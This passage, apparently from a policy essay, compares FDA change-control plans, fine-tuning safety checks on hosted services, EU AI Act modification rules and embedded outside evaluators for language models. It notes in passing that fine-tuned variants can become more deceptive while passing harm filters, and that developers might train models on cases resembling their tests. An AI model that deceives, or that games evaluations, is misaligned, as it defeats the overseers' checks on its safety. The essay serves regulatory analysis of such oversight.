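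This disagreement predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after an advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. According to MedTech Dive, in a separate consultation on monitoring, patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements. AdvaMed has also asked the government to expand the use of change plans. The plans reduce the number of submissions, so the industry's support is not evidence that they would work for language models.

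### UpDoc: a conversational device with a change plan

One device already on the market has both a conversational interface and a change plan. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their clinician. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking, and the software tells them how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, and the agency's database entry and clearance letter both confirm that the clearance included a change plan.

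It is less clear whether UpDoc counts as generative AI. The company announced in June 2026 that the product uses language models to talk to patients, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Yet after the FDA published its discussion paper, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI. The FDA's public *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. The company's and the spokesperson's statements could both be true if the FDA looks only at the part of the software that makes medical decisions, since Digital Health Insights reports that the language model does not decide whether to change a dose.

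The summary of the plan is unusually detailed. It refers to six categories of change but describes only five:

1. Adjusting default values and definitions, including the maximum insulin dose a clinician can set.
2. Adding newly approved insulins and updating their dosing ranges.
3. Adding dosing features, such as calculations based on the carbohydrates in a meal.
4. Changing the user interface, including adding languages such as Spanish and Mandarin.
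5. Accepting data from new sources, such as other glucose monitors.

The missing sixth may be a counting error or something left out of the public version. None of the five covers retraining or replacing a language model.

Every change must pass all of the company's software tests. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and imported data must match manually entered values exactly. The criteria can be this strict because the plan covers ordinary software, whose outputs can be checked against an exact right answer. Nobody could sensibly require a language model to give identical answers before and after an update.

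UpDoc's design avoids much of the problem. If a language model handles the conversation and fixed rules calculate the dose, a change in the model can't alter the rules, though it could alter their inputs. If a new model more often recorded a spoken "one forty" as 114, the rules would correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. The manufacturer would have to test how accurately the model records what patients say, but that is far easier than testing its character.

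### Three ways to change a model

A device's change plan binds one manufacturer, which makes the changes itself, keeps records under a quality system and faces penalties if it departs from the plan. By contrast, many different parties can change a language model. Its developer can retrain it, customers can fine-tune it through a hosted service, and anyone can fine-tune it if the developer has published its weights (its parameters).

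| | Developer retrains its own model | Customer uses a hosted service | Anyone fine-tunes published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the training data | Developer | Customer | Whoever makes the variant |
| Who knows the variant exists | Developer | Developer and customer | Perhaps only its maker |
| Who can insist on a test before use | Developer | Developer | Nobody, in general |
| Who can withdraw the variant | Developer | Developer | Nobody, once others have copies |

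Like a device manufacturer, a developer that retrains its own model can write a protocol, test each version against the original and the latest release, and hold back a version that fails. But it may not be legally required to do so. A company that writes its own protocol can usually rewrite it when a commercially important model misses a criterion.

With a hosted service, the customer supplies examples and the developer runs the training on its own computers, so the developer can impose a test even though it didn't plan the change. OpenAI's 2025 documentation described screening customers' training data and then testing the finished model in 13 categories of harm. If too many answers in a category failed, OpenAI blocked the model. Microsoft described similar checks before and after training on its Azure service.

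These checks are the closest thing in the fine-tuning market to a change plan, because they have a fixed test, a threshold and a rule against releasing models that fail. But they test for harmful content, such as hate or instructions for violence, so a variant that has become more deceptive can still pass. They also use the same categories for every customer, even though Dubiński and colleagues found that some variants misbehave mainly on prompts that resemble their training data.

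A hosted service could do more because it has access to the training data. It could generate test prompts in the style of each customer's examples and compare the variant's answers with the original model's. It could also count how many times a customer retrains after a failure, to limit the chance that a bad variant passes by luck. The customer could declare what the variant is for, since a good protocol needs the customer's knowledge of the use as well as the developer's knowledge of the model.

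Publishing weights removes most of these options. People can make a variant without permission, and the original developer may never learn of it. Licenses don't make up for this. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came with permissive licenses that let people modify and redistribute them without any safety test. Meta's license for Llama 3.3 prohibits certain uses but also doesn't require a test of each variant.

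Under device law, a company that fine-tunes published weights and sells the result as a medical device becomes the manufacturer and must show that the device is safe and effective, whoever trained the original model. Other regulated industries could adopt the same rule. It would not cover variants that people run privately or put into unregulated products, and for those only a guarantee established before the weights are published would help.

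### The European rules on modification

The EU's AI Act covers both planned changes and changes made by others, with separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them.

The rules for high-risk systems come closest to the FDA's. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes from reassessment if the provider documented them in advance. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. So does anyone who makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose, even if the system is built on a general-purpose model. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool could become its provider.

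Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing up to another year.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explained when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, and the original is one of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

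Very few fine-tuned models come anywhere near this. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When someone fine-tunes all of a model's parameters, the number of parameters is the same as in the original training, so the comparison depends only on the amount of text, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. The insecure-code experiment used 6,000 examples. At 500 tokens each, that is 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold.

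The rule has some merits, since computation is fairly easy to measure and the Commission had good reason not to impose a model provider's paperwork on every small company that fine-tunes a chatbot. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the threshold. But the threshold is close to useless for deciding which variants need a new safety evaluation, because experiments have repeatedly changed a model's character with tiny amounts of training.

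By contrast, the guidelines treat a developer's own later training as part of the same model's life, so the developer's duties continue through each update. For the most powerful models, these duties include evaluating the model and reducing serious risks. The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. European law thus covers changes a developer makes to its own model but mostly doesn't cover small changes made by others, unless the resulting system falls under the rules for high-risk systems.

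### Who verifies that a developer followed the protocol

A change plan leaves the manufacturer to test its own updates, so the plan's credibility depends on someone else being able to check those tests. FDA investigators can enter a device company's premises at reasonable times and examine its records, and a company that refuses them breaks the law. Inspections are occasional, and an investigator may look at only some updates. Still, a manufacturer that released a version after a failed test would have to hide or falsify records that an investigator could ask to see.

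AI developers have recently agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. It compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

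Embedded evaluators may understand a developer's work much better than an occasional inspector, because they are present while the company makes decisions and may hear about a worrying result before anyone writes it up. But their legal position is weaker. Unlike bank examiners, who work for the government, they are there because the company agreed to it, and the announcements don't give them the power to seize a product or stop a release.

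An evaluator with this kind of access could check whether the company kept to a protocol, which is easier than judging a model's character. The evaluator could confirm that the company set its criteria before training, count the failed attempts, and see whether anyone trained the model on cases similar to the test. WSGR reports that the FDA, in its paper, raises another possible role for outsiders by asking whether qualified third parties could keep test data secret from manufacturers and run some of the tests themselves. That would make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for a particular test.

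Six people could not examine every variant that customers make through a hosted service, but they could test the service by submitting datasets known to produce bad variants and counting how many the checks stop. Repeating this with harmless datasets would give the false-alarm rate. When weights are published, there is no service to test, and no company has records of all the variants.
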